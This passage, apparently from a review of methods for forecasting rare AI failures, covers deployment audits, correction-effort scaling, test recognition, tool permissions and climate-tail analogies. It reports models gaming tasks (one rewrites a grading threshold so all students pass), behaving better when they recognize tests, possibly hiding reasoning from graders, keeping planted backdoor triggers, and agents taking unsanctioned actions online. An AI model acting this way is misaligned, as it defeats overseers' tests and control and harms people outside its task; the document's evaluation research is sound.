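Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehavior that were not on their list. In retrospect, their audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. After the release of GPT-5.4, an audit of real traffic found nothing new. They had calculated beforehand that this result would rule out new failures occurring in at least 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000.

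The calculation assumes that the audit always detects a new failure that appears at least ten times in the sample. A failure at the floor would appear 700,000 × 0.0000286 = 20 times on average, and the probability that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. With at most ten new kinds of failure, the probability of missing at least one is at most 5%.

The audit quickly loses power below the floor. A failure in one reply in 100,000 would appear about seven times and would reach ten appearances only 17% of the time. A failure in one reply in a million would be absent from about half of samples. A new failure just below the floor would still occur almost 290 times a day at ten million daily replies.

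The floor also depends on how well the auditor can detect new kinds of failure. The only evidence that it can is its detection of calculator hacking, a fairly common behavior. Subtle misbehavior could appear far more than ten times without the auditor recognizing it as a failure.

This floor doesn't apply to known categories, because a dedicated grader checks every reply for them. The extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 was below it. But counting failures becomes unreliable at such low rates. For catastrophic failures as rare as one in 10 million conversations, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. This would help with depth extrapolation, but not with failures that only a new model's abilities or tools make possible.

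### Forecasting from the training data

A developer may want a forecast before the new model exists. In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict whether fine-tuning on a small dataset would make a model misbehave. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some datasets contained flawed answers in one narrow field, some were harmless, and some were ordinary training data with bad examples mixed in.

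For each kind of failure, the models answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each. A failure counted as having emerged if fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers significantly, and by more than harmless fine-tuning did, so this test also measured a change in an average rate.

Chen and colleagues withheld the five models that scored highest on a public capability index, along with the test datasets. The forecaster had to predict 426 outcomes for new models trained on new data. It used four numbers, all available before training:

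- how often this kind of failure emerged in weaker models,
- how consistently the dataset pushes toward this failure,
- how strongly it pushes toward any failure,
- how often the untrained model already chooses the misaligned answer.

A language model read the dataset and supplied the two ratings of the data. A logistic regression then turned the four numbers into a probability. Chen and colleagues chose this simple formula because more flexible ones fitted the weaker models closely but did worse on stronger ones.

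If we pick one case where the failure emerged and one where it didn't, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best of the 17 frontier models that made forecasts without such training reached 65%. The forecaster's mean squared error was 0.134, a modest improvement over the 0.172 that would result from giving every case a probability of 22%, roughly the share of test cases where failures emerged.

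This method made better predictions than forecasters who had seen how weaker models behaved after training on the same data, even though it never used those outcomes. Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Both results suggest that a developer should examine the next model's training data before extending a trend from previous models.

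The study is a weak test of extrapolation to much stronger models. One of the five "strongest" models has only 9 billion parameters, and the forecaster did equally well whether the researchers withheld those five or a random selection, so forecasts for the stronger models in this group were apparently no less accurate. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

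They also warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect open-ended behavior. When they used the forecaster to remove risky training examples, the resulting models usually gave fewer misaligned answers. But in simulated conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

### How the effort of correction grows

Canale's preprint, from October 2026, asks how much work it takes to correct a failure as models grow. The *burden* B is the effort needed to bring a failure rate below a fixed target, and the hypothesis is that

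B(N) = aN^α,

where N is the number of parameters. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. If α is above 1, correcting the failure takes an ever larger share of a budget that grows in proportion to size.

The preprint warns that a slope fitted on small models may be too low for larger ones. Suppose the total burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents. The slope on a log-log plot at size N is then the average of those exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total at that size. As N grows, the terms with larger exponents make up more of the total, so the slope rises. Its rate of increase with log N equals the weighted variance of the exponents, which is never negative.

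For example, let 90% of the burden at the smallest size grow as N^0.5 and the other 10% as N^1.2:

| Size, relative to the smallest model | Total burden | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 34 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 6,400 | 1.19 |

A straight line through the first two sizes on a log-log plot gives a burden of about 1,160 at the largest size, 5.5 times too low. The same algebra applies to a failure rate that adds up several kinds of failure, if each follows its own power law and stays well below 100%. A kind of failure that contributes little to the total in small models can then make up most of it in large ones.

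In one of two preregistered measurements, Canale reanalyzed public data on Pythia text classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to resist attacks on tasks such as spam detection. The computation needed to bring the attackers' success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A fit that left out the largest model correctly predicted the computation for that model, but with a wide interval. The smaller models had trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, and Canale thinks this may have made the exponent look too low.

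The other measurement used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each received the same kind of corrective fine-tuning until it met the target for a given failure:

| Failure | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent of the computation needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | between 37% and 48% throughout | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
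| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

A failure can therefore become more common in larger models without becoming proportionally harder to remove. For agreement with the user, the interval includes 1, so Canale draws no conclusion about whether the effort of removing it rises in proportion.

The registered plan included only one training run for agreement at 72 billion parameters. That run barely met the target, and it took far more examples than the trend predicted, which looked like a break in the trend. Two additional runs met the target as quickly as the runs at 14 and 32 billion parameters had, so the apparent break came from one unlucky run. Because large models are expensive to train, the size closest to the one being forecast often has the fewest runs.

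Results for the other two failures, false answers and risky preferences, also became less favorable at the largest model sizes. In an exploratory fit that allowed the slope to change, the local exponents at 72 billion parameters were about 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky preferences, both with wide intervals. A repetition on Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters again gave exponents below 1, but the result for risky preferences depended on the smallest model.

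Canale also planted a hidden behavior in five models of up to 14 billion parameters, so that they gave a hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning removed the behavior within 256 examples if the training prompts included the trigger. When the training prompts lacked the trigger, the behavior survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The effort needed to correct known failures can therefore follow a regular trend while a failure that the training prompts do not trigger remains.

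These experiments measure the work needed to lower average rates on two-choice questions using small add-on adjustments to existing models. They do not count the work of discovering failures, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. The exponents do not directly forecast the failure tail.

### Larger models can be safer and more dangerous

Direct comparisons of models of different sizes give conflicting results on whether unsafe behavior rises or falls with size. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents 40 office-like tasks in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule was the easiest way to reach a performance target. Each task came in two wordings. A panel of AI judges decided whether the agent had intentionally broken the rule.

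A revised version of the benchmark compares two pairs of models from 2025 and 2026:

| Models | Same result | Larger model worse | Larger model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 to 120 billion parameters | 82.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters to Max-Preview | 82.5% | 1.2% | 16.2% |

Each pair has 80 cases, so the gpt-oss row means that 10 cases got worse and 4 got better. If size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the decline could be chance. The Qwen3.6 split of 13 to 1 is much harder to explain by chance. But Max-Preview's size is unpublished, and Li and colleagues can only presume that the two Qwen models were trained similarly.

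Their transcripts suggest how greater ability can make a model's behavior either worse or better. One task set a target of an 85% pass rate for students. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading script, got 71% and stopped. The larger one read the script, found the setting for the passing grade, and tried other values until every student passed. In a medical task, the larger Qwen model recognized that a patient might need surgery and ordered an expensive scan, which the smaller model had skipped to meet a cost target.

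Newer models were not consistently safer either. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The only two changes clearly larger than sampling noise were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20 and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. These rates come from a stress test, and Li and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates for ordinary use.

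Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested more model sizes in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. They asked 18 open models, from 3 to 671 billion parameters, to plan 1,044 robot tasks that contained an unstated danger, such as putting down a knife near a child. They used a fixed set of rules to judge whether each plan worked and whether it was safe.

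For every tenfold increase in model size, the share of tasks with a working plan rose by 26.8 percentage points. The share with a plan that both worked and was safe rose by 12.0 points, or 0.45 times as fast (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55). The share in which the model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan worked, rose by only 4.5 points.

Subtracting the two slopes shows that working but unsafe plans also increased, by 26.8 − 12.0 = 14.8 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models produced more safe plans and more dangerous ones because the small models mostly produced plans that didn't work at all. Whether size improves safety here therefore depends on whether we count safe plans or unsafe ones.

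Zhang and colleagues found that the share of safe working plans roughly equals the share of working plans multiplied by the rate of danger avoidance. A forecaster can therefore predict the two factors separately, as with refusals and ability in long contexts. The best models already produce working plans nearly 100% of the time, so nearly all further gains in the share of safe working plans have to come from avoiding danger.

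Model size predicts that second factor poorly. The open models avoided danger in 38% to 57% of tasks, while three proprietary models that reason before answering did so in 71% to 81%. Other proprietary models and open reasoning models stayed below 57%, which suggests that some difference in training matters, though nobody outside the companies can identify it.

### When a model recognizes the test

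Suppose a model recognizes a share r of test prompts as tests and behaves better on those. If it fails at rate f when it doesn't recognize a test and at rate g when it does, the measured failure rate is

(1 − r)f + rg.

Suppose a model fails at a rate f of 1% in real use and on tests it doesn't recognize as tests, and at a rate g of 0.1% on tests it does recognize. If it recognizes 10% of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.91%. If a later model with the same f and g recognizes 90%, the measured rate drops to 0.19%, although the rate in real use is still 1%. Even if the later model fails twice as often in real use, its measured rate is 0.29%. In either case, a developer who fits a trend to the measured rates would forecast further improvement.

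Williams and colleagues checked how easily GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. They showed separate copies of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. For every kind of conventional test, the copies labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were recognizable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

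A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. In tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained explicit mentions of being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how someone might judge or oversee its answer appeared in 62% to 76% of those tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. Automatic monitors also flagged such reasoning as influencing its decisions more often in the tests than in simulated deployment.

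Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem because its prompts come from real users. On all three measures, its rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

These measurements cover a single model, so they don't show that recognition increases with capability. Canale's review cites a benchmark of situational awareness on which larger models score higher, but no one ran it on models that differ only in size. The direction of the bias is also uncertain. A model that treats a scenario as fictional might break a rule it would follow in real use, which would make the measured rate too high.

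Explicit mentions of testing in real conversations fell from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. These counts can't establish how much test recognition changed, because GPT-5.4 may have classified conversations as tests less often, or it may only have written this down less often.

The graders have a similar weakness. The GPT-5 grader detects dishonesty by reading the model's reasoning as well as its reply, for instance to see whether the model knew that a claim was false. Williams and colleagues warn that later models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The same grader would then find fewer failures even if the models were no more honest, and a plot of failure rate against model version would falsely suggest progress.

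## New tools and permissions

Permissions have no natural order, unlike context lengths, where 256,000 tokens is three doublings from 32,000. There is no comparable distance between an agent that can read a company's files and one that can also send email. A developer who tests an agent with a calendar, a calculator and a search tool therefore gets three separate results, with no trend to extrapolate to an email tool. The number of permissions is a poor scale, because three tools that only read data may carry less risk than one that moves money.

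A new permission can also make a previously impossible failure possible. For example, an agent without an email tool cannot email a confidential file to an outsider. After 1,000 runs without this failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate, but that limit does not apply once the agent has the tool.

*RT-Safe* (2026) measured a jump of this kind after lifting a different sort of restriction. It compared two modes of simulated environments across 288 pairings of a model and a task. In one, the simulation froze while the model decided what to do, so nothing could hit the agent during that time. In the other, the simulation kept running, and other objects hit the agent 34.31 times per episode while the model was deciding. Collisions caused by the agents' own actions also rose, from 3.31 to 6.38 per episode, although the agents chose shorter moves.

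### Three factors in place of a trend

Instead of extending a trend, the developer can split the risk into three factors:

P(failure) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt)

For the email tool, an opportunity is a run in which the agent has read confidential material and has a reason to email an outsider. Suppose 20% of runs contain an opportunity, the agent tries to send the material in one of every 1,000 such runs, and a filter stops half the attempts. The failure probability is then 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 runs.

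The developer can estimate each factor separately. They can use the existing agent's logs to estimate how often opportunities would arise. Testers can send confidential test files themselves and count how many get past the filter. To measure the attempt rate, they have to offer the model the tool, but this can be a mock version that records each call and sends nothing.

Splitting the risk into factors also reduces the number of test runs needed. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Showing that the attempt rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without an attempt, provided testers build an opportunity into every run. The second result gives the same limit on failures if the other two factors are known and their product is at most 0.1.

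The forecast assumes that each factor carries over to the deployed agent. But the new permission can change any of them:

| Assumption | Opportunity | Attempt | Success | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors carry over | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The agent attempts ten times as often | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Users also give it twice as many tasks with an opportunity | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20 |
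| It also retries when the filter stops it | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 36 |

The success factor has to be the success rate of the attempts the agent actually makes. Suppose the filter blocks every attempt in half of the opportunities and none in the other half, and the agent makes all its attempts where the filter blocks nothing. Testers who spread their attempts evenly across all the opportunities would measure a success rate of 0.5, but the agent's would be 1, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of two.

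The product is also an average over runs, not an estimate of the failure tail, so it can be low even if the agent always makes the attempt on a few tasks.

### Whether the attempt rate carries over

The attempt rate is the factor most likely to change with the permission. Researchers can test whether it changes by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the tool.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, did this with eight open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and harmful requests from AgentHarm, the collection also used to study refusals in long contexts. In one condition the models had no tools. In another they could see the relevant tools but had instructions to reply in ordinary text. In a third they had instructions to act through the tools. These are the shares of requests that five of the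 models did not refuse:

| Model | No tools | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.2% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 18.9% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | 44.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.5% | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 27.5% | 35.8% | 54.6% |

All eight models refused less often when they were given tools, and less often still when told to use them. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools had only small and inconsistent effects. Providing tools therefore seems to affect refusals more than describing the model as an agent does.

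Making the tools visible multiplied the share of unrefused requests by about 1.3 for Ministral-3-8B and about 55 for gpt-oss-20b. If the attempt rate in the email example rose by the same factors, the forecast would range from 1.3 to 55 failures per 10,000 runs. The factor for gpt-oss-20b is very imprecise because its starting rate is so close to zero.

Rodríguez and colleagues also scored models differently with and without tools, which may explain part of the difference in results. A model without tools can't attempt a harmful action, so they had a safety classifier judge its text. When the model had tools, they looked for calls to the relevant functions. The requests were openly harmful, so the experiment measured compliance, not how often an agent does harm during ordinary work.

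Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used ordinary requests instead. Two older open models handled bank transfers under a rule that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums. With each prompt, the models either could only write a reply or also had a working transfer tool. These are the shares of runs with the tool in which the model broke the rule or tried to:

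| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wording | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rule. According to the paper's abstract, neither did Mistral, but the results section lists such advice from Mistral in 2% of the requests that claimed authority and 18% of those that involved arithmetic or an emergency. Mistral's rate for emergencies was therefore 18% with or without the tool. No single multiplier describes the tool's effect on either model, so a developer would have to measure the attempt rate on the kinds of request that users will send.

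Instructions can also change the attempt rate while the tools stay the same. In Li and colleagues' office-like tasks, gpt-oss-120b broke rules in 27.5% of runs when the prompt only stated a performance target, and in 45.0% when the prompt required the model to meet it. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios, so the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is 8.81%. In the email example, an attempt rate of 8.81% would mean about 88 failures per 10,000 runs.

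Researchers also need to measure attempts and successes in the same runs. Yu and colleagues report that, on requests involving arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. The attempts come from runs in which software blocked forbidden transfers, and the completed violations from runs in which it let them through, so the ratio of one half isn't the success rate of either setup.

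A mock tool measures the attempt rate correctly only if the model behaves as it would with a working one. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) offers some support for this assumption, since six frontier models attempted forbidden calls about equally often whether or not software blocked them.

### Permissions that are harmful only together

To forecast the risk of several permissions at once, the developer could test each one separately and add up the effects:

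rate = r₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀x₁₀

Here xᵢ is 1 if the agent has permission i and 0 otherwise, r₀ is the rate without any of the permissions, and βᵢ is the increase measured with permission i alone. Measuring r₀ and every βᵢ takes only 11 tests for ten permissions, but the formula assumes that the effect of one permission doesn't depend on the others.

An agent can leak private files only if it can both read them and send messages. Neither permission changes the leak rate by itself, so the additive model forecasts no leaks for an agent with both. Multiplying the effects doesn't help, for the same reason. The developer can add a term β₁₂x₁x₂ for the pair, but needs a test with both permissions to estimate it.

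*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may be able to reach it together if some capability requires two others at once. Testing components one at a time therefore can't guarantee that the combined system is safe.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how common risky pairs are among *skills*, add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. They scanned 1,520 skills from a public registry for ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of these skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination by themselves, but the scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of them because the two skills' combined abilities matched a forbidden combination.

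Most of these flags were false alarms. Based on a human reviewer's check of 200 flagged cases, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of all flags are real risks (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%). About 4% of all pairs would then be risky, assuming that when a pair has several flags, they are either all right or all wrong. Ten skills drawn at random from the 651 form 45 pairs, so they would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average. Real users choose skills that suit their work, so their selections could contain more or fewer risky pairs.

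How often an agent tries to exploit a risky pair depends on the model. Wang and colleagues directly asked three Claude models for a harmful sequence of actions that certain pairs made possible. Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 issued only the first step in eight and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. A developer who changes models can keep the list of risky pairs but has to measure how often the new model tries to exploit them.

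Ten permissions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, including the one with no permissions:

| Permissions enabled | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 10 |
| Two | 45 |
| Three | 120 |
| Four or more | 848 |

A developer who tests every combination of up to two of ten permissions covers 56 of the 1,024 possible cases. At 3,000 runs per case, this takes 168,000 runs, while testing every case would take about three million. The smaller test misses every failure that requires three permissions. For example, an agent might be able to read private data, browse web pages written by strangers and send messages. Instructions hidden in a web page could then make it leak the data, which can't happen if any of the three permissions is missing.

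An option that needs fewer tests is to run the agent with all ten permissions enabled, because this setup contains every smaller combination. The results won't show which permissions caused a failure, and the measured failure rate is an upper limit for the smaller combinations only if extra permissions never make the agent safer.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept a harmful request fixed and changed only the skills described to six models from other companies. The models agreed to the request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. The trials were few and measured only written agreement, but they don't support the assumption that more permissions always mean more attempts. A developer who tests a model only with the full set of skills could therefore underestimate how often it would attempt harm with fewer.

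### Simulated and real tools

Testing a dangerous permission with real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so testers often use imitations. Sandboxed tests use isolated copies of tools, while emulated tests have a language model invent the tools' responses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed existing benchmarks and found that those with more realistic environments consistently reported higher rates of unsafe behavior for similar risks. It also cites a false positive rate of 31.2% for emulated tools. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using real tools. That would require testing the same model on the same tasks with both real and imitation tools.

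The agentic part of OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closer to such a test. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's internal coding sessions through the same model with simulated tools, and its failure rates were similar to those in the real sessions. This is evidence that simulated tools can reproduce average failure rates for familiar work.

The same approach would be harder to use for a new permission. The simulator's realism depended partly on the original sessions and past tool responses, which contain nothing from a tool that didn't exist yet. Williams and colleagues also found the original session less useful when the new model took a very different path, which a new tool makes more likely. They warn against treating their results as evidence that the forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden, large change in what a model can do.

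### 122 runs with internet access

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a count of failures under one broad permission, open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
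|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate in this setting was 10 in 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% interval would be about 4% to 15% if the runs had been independent and had come from a single system. But they came from more than one model, and the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the overall rate depends on how many runs each model received. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

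The conditions also differed from those of a public release. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. But unsanctioned actions also occurred in runs with correct instructions. The agents were not specifically told to avoid using the internet in this way.

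Every run offered an opportunity, so the 8.2% is close to an attempt rate. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a human reviewer rejected malicious code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A success factor measured with alert reviewers wouldn't carry over to a deployment without them.

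AISI can't yet say how likely such behavior is in other settings. More informative tests would keep the internet access and change one other condition at a time, such as the filters or the prompt. The same runs without internet access would not have provided a useful comparison, since the rate of actions on the live internet would necessarily have been zero.

AISI considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

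## What climate records and accelerated life tests show

Climate scientists and reliability engineers have extrapolated along covariates for decades, and some of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened. The climate evidence concerns tails because it consists of each year's hottest day or heaviest rainfall. Accelerated life tests mostly measure typical lifetimes, so estimating the earliest failures from them requires a further assumption.

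### Tails that follow global temperature

For yearly maxima, climate scientists use the generalized extreme value distribution. Besides the scale σ and shape γ, it has a *location parameter* μ, which sets the level around which the maxima lie. To let the distribution change with the climate, analysts usually write

μ = μ₀ + μ₁T,

where T is global mean temperature. If the scale and shape stay constant, each degree of global warming moves the whole distribution up by μ₁ degrees. The endpoint moves with it, since for a negative shape it lies at μ + σ/|γ|.

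A constant scale is a modeling choice. *Nonstationary extreme value analysis for event attribution combining climate models and observations* (Robin and Ribes, 2020) fitted such distributions to extreme heat in a large set of climate simulations, and its tests suggested that both the location and the scale should vary.

### The heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021, a heatwave broke temperature records across the northwestern United States and western Canada. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) averaged daily maximum temperatures over a region that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took the highest value of each year. They fitted an extreme value distribution to these yearly maxima, letting its location parameter vary with global mean temperature while keeping its scale and shape constant.

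This model described the years up to 2020 very well. Its fitted upper endpoint for 2021 was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C. The region reached 39.7 °C that year. Global mean temperature in 2021 was close to that of the preceding years, so the fit failed mainly at depth extrapolation, even without being applied to a much warmer climate.

Philip and colleagues tried two other fits. The *return period* in the table is the average number of years between events at least as extreme, in the climate of 2021:

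| Fit | Shape | Return period of the 2021 event |
|---|---|---|
| Years up to 2020 | about −0.4 | none, because the event lies above the endpoint |
| Years up to 2020, with the endpoint forced above 39.7 °C | about −0.2 | at least 10,000 years |
| All years including 2021 | between −0.5 and 0 | about 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

Analysts normally leave out the event that prompted a study, because a region chosen for its extreme value isn't a fair sample. Philip and colleagues nevertheless used the fit that includes 2021 for their estimates, while calling none of the three fully satisfying. A single observation thus changed the answer from "impossible" to once in 1,000 years. The same kind of fit at individual weather stations gave these results:

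| Station | Earlier record | 2021 | Estimated return period | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | 41.7 °C | 46.7 °C | 700 years | 70 years |
| Seattle | 39.4 °C | 42.2 °C | 300 years | 40 years |
| New Westminster, near Vancouver | 37.6 °C | 41.4 °C | 1,000 years | 70 years |

The event may have been very bad luck, a rare draw from the same distribution as earlier heatwaves. Or feedbacks that ordinary summers don't trigger may have amplified the heat. In that case the event came from a different population, and Philip and colleagues wouldn't expect their method to work. They assumed bad luck and left the alternative to later research.

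They support the bad-luck explanation by estimating that the world's land holds about 60 separate areas as large as the one affected. An event expected once in 1,000 years in any given area would then occur somewhere about every 15 years. This makes the heatwave less surprising, but it doesn't make the fit to the years before 2021 correct, because a value above the true endpoint can't occur in any area.

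The weather offers some support for both explanations. According to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), a strong ridge of high pressure sat over the region, strengthened by heat released in a cyclone over the Pacific. Near-maximum midsummer sunshine, sinking air and offshore winds added to the heat at the surface. Similar conditions occurred in past heatwaves, but several of those conditions were exceptionally strong in 2021. Philip and colleagues found that the circulation pattern was probably not exceptional, although the temperatures were.

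Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining the unexplainable* that weather services accurately predicted the temperatures several days in advance. The forecasts started from the current state of the atmosphere and applied physical laws, so they didn't depend on how hot earlier summers had been. Forecasting several days ahead is much easier than estimating a tail years ahead, but it shows that a physical model could produce values that the statistical fit had ruled out.

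### Corrections after the event

Zhang and colleagues refitted the tail at 438 stations in the American part of the region, using only data from 1950 to 2020. In the simplest version, they fitted each station separately, with greenhouse gas levels as the only covariate. They then added drought, the state of the tropical Pacific and urbanization. A further version required nearby stations to have similar parameters, and the full version also allowed for heatwaves that hit many stations at once.

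Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, compared similar versions worldwide. They withheld about 1,540 extraordinary yearly maxima from 7,992 stations and checked whether the fitted endpoint was at least 90% likely to lie above each one:

| Version of the model | Stations where the 2021 heat passed the estimated endpoint | Withheld maxima very likely below the endpoint |
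|---|---|---|
| Separate stations, greenhouse gases only | over 38% | 16.2% |
| Separate stations, more covariates | 28% | 11.8% |
| Similar parameters at nearby stations | 10.3% | 93.9% |
| Shared heatwaves as well | 3.4% | 85.7% |

Pooling data across stations helped far more than adding covariates. In the worldwide test, adding covariates without pooling made the results worse, because each station had too little data to estimate their effects.

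These improvements are weaker evidence about forecasting than they look. Zhang and colleagues kept the 2021 temperatures out of the fit, but they designed the model knowing which event it had to explain. Leaving out only urbanization would have raised the 3.4% to 9.4%. They also calculated the 2021 endpoint using that summer's drought index, which depends partly on temperature and wouldn't have been available beforehand.

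In the worldwide test, Risser and colleagues chose the withheld values because they were extreme. Removing a record's most extreme values shortens the tail fitted to the rest, and any model with a high endpoint does well on a test made up only of such values. A model with no endpoint would always pass. The pooled versions also assigned the withheld events a higher probability, but that score favors long tails for the same reason. Many of the events date from the 1930s, including 342 from 1936, so the test mostly measures depth extrapolation rather than extrapolation to a warmer climate.

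Physical limits can also help correct statistical fits. *Integration of physical bound constraints to alleviate shortcomings of statistical models* reports that, in the middle latitudes of a climate model, physical estimates of the highest possible temperatures are 3 to 8 °C above the endpoints of statistical fits. If the same gap applied to the region that Philip and colleagues studied, the endpoint would rise from 35.5 °C to between 38.5 and 43.5 °C, which includes the observed 39.7 °C.

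### Tests inside climate simulations

A climate simulation can supply thousands of years of data, so researchers can fit a tail to a short stretch and compare it with the simulation's long-run statistics. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* (Zeder, Sippel and colleagues, 2023) found that the usual fits underestimate the rarest temperatures and so make extreme heatwaves look rarer than they are. *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records* (Zeder, Sippel and Fischer, 2023) describes the procedure, which fitted the tail to 71-year stretches of single runs and took the true 100-year temperature from 84 or 90 pooled runs.

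The bias disappeared in large samples and was worse while the climate was changing. Including the extreme event in the fit didn't remove it. A related conference paper, *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?* (Zeder, Sippel and Fischer, 2023), reports that Bayesian estimation partly reduced the bias and that the usual symmetric confidence intervals misrepresented the uncertainty.

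By contrast, *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* found that estimates from short pieces of the simulations were widely scattered but centered on the truth. The two results are compatible because this study estimated the change in extreme temperatures between two climates, and a bias that affects both about equally cancels out of the difference. A developer might likewise estimate the change in risk between two context lengths more reliably than the risk at either length.

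Li, Zwiers and colleagues (2019) studied extreme rainfall in 35 runs of a North American climate model covering 1951 to 2100 (*How Much Information Is Required to Well Constrain Local Estimates*). Warmer air can hold more water vapor, which is a physical reason to expect extreme rainfall to grow by a roughly constant percentage per degree of warming. They let the location, scale and shape of the fitted distribution depend on global temperature, and summarized the fitted changes as a growth rate r, so that warming of ΔT multiplies extreme rainfall by (1 + r)^ΔT.

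A single run about as long as a real weather record couldn't determine r well enough to forecast local extremes reliably. With all 35 runs and data from neighboring locations, the forecasts for later periods were accurate over more than 90% of the land area. However, Li and colleagues estimated the rates used in these forecasts from the full period up to 2100, including the warm decades they then predicted, so this wasn't an edge hold-out. The result shows that one formula can describe both the cooler and the warmer climate in this model, but it doesn't show that data from the cooler part alone would have been enough to find that formula.

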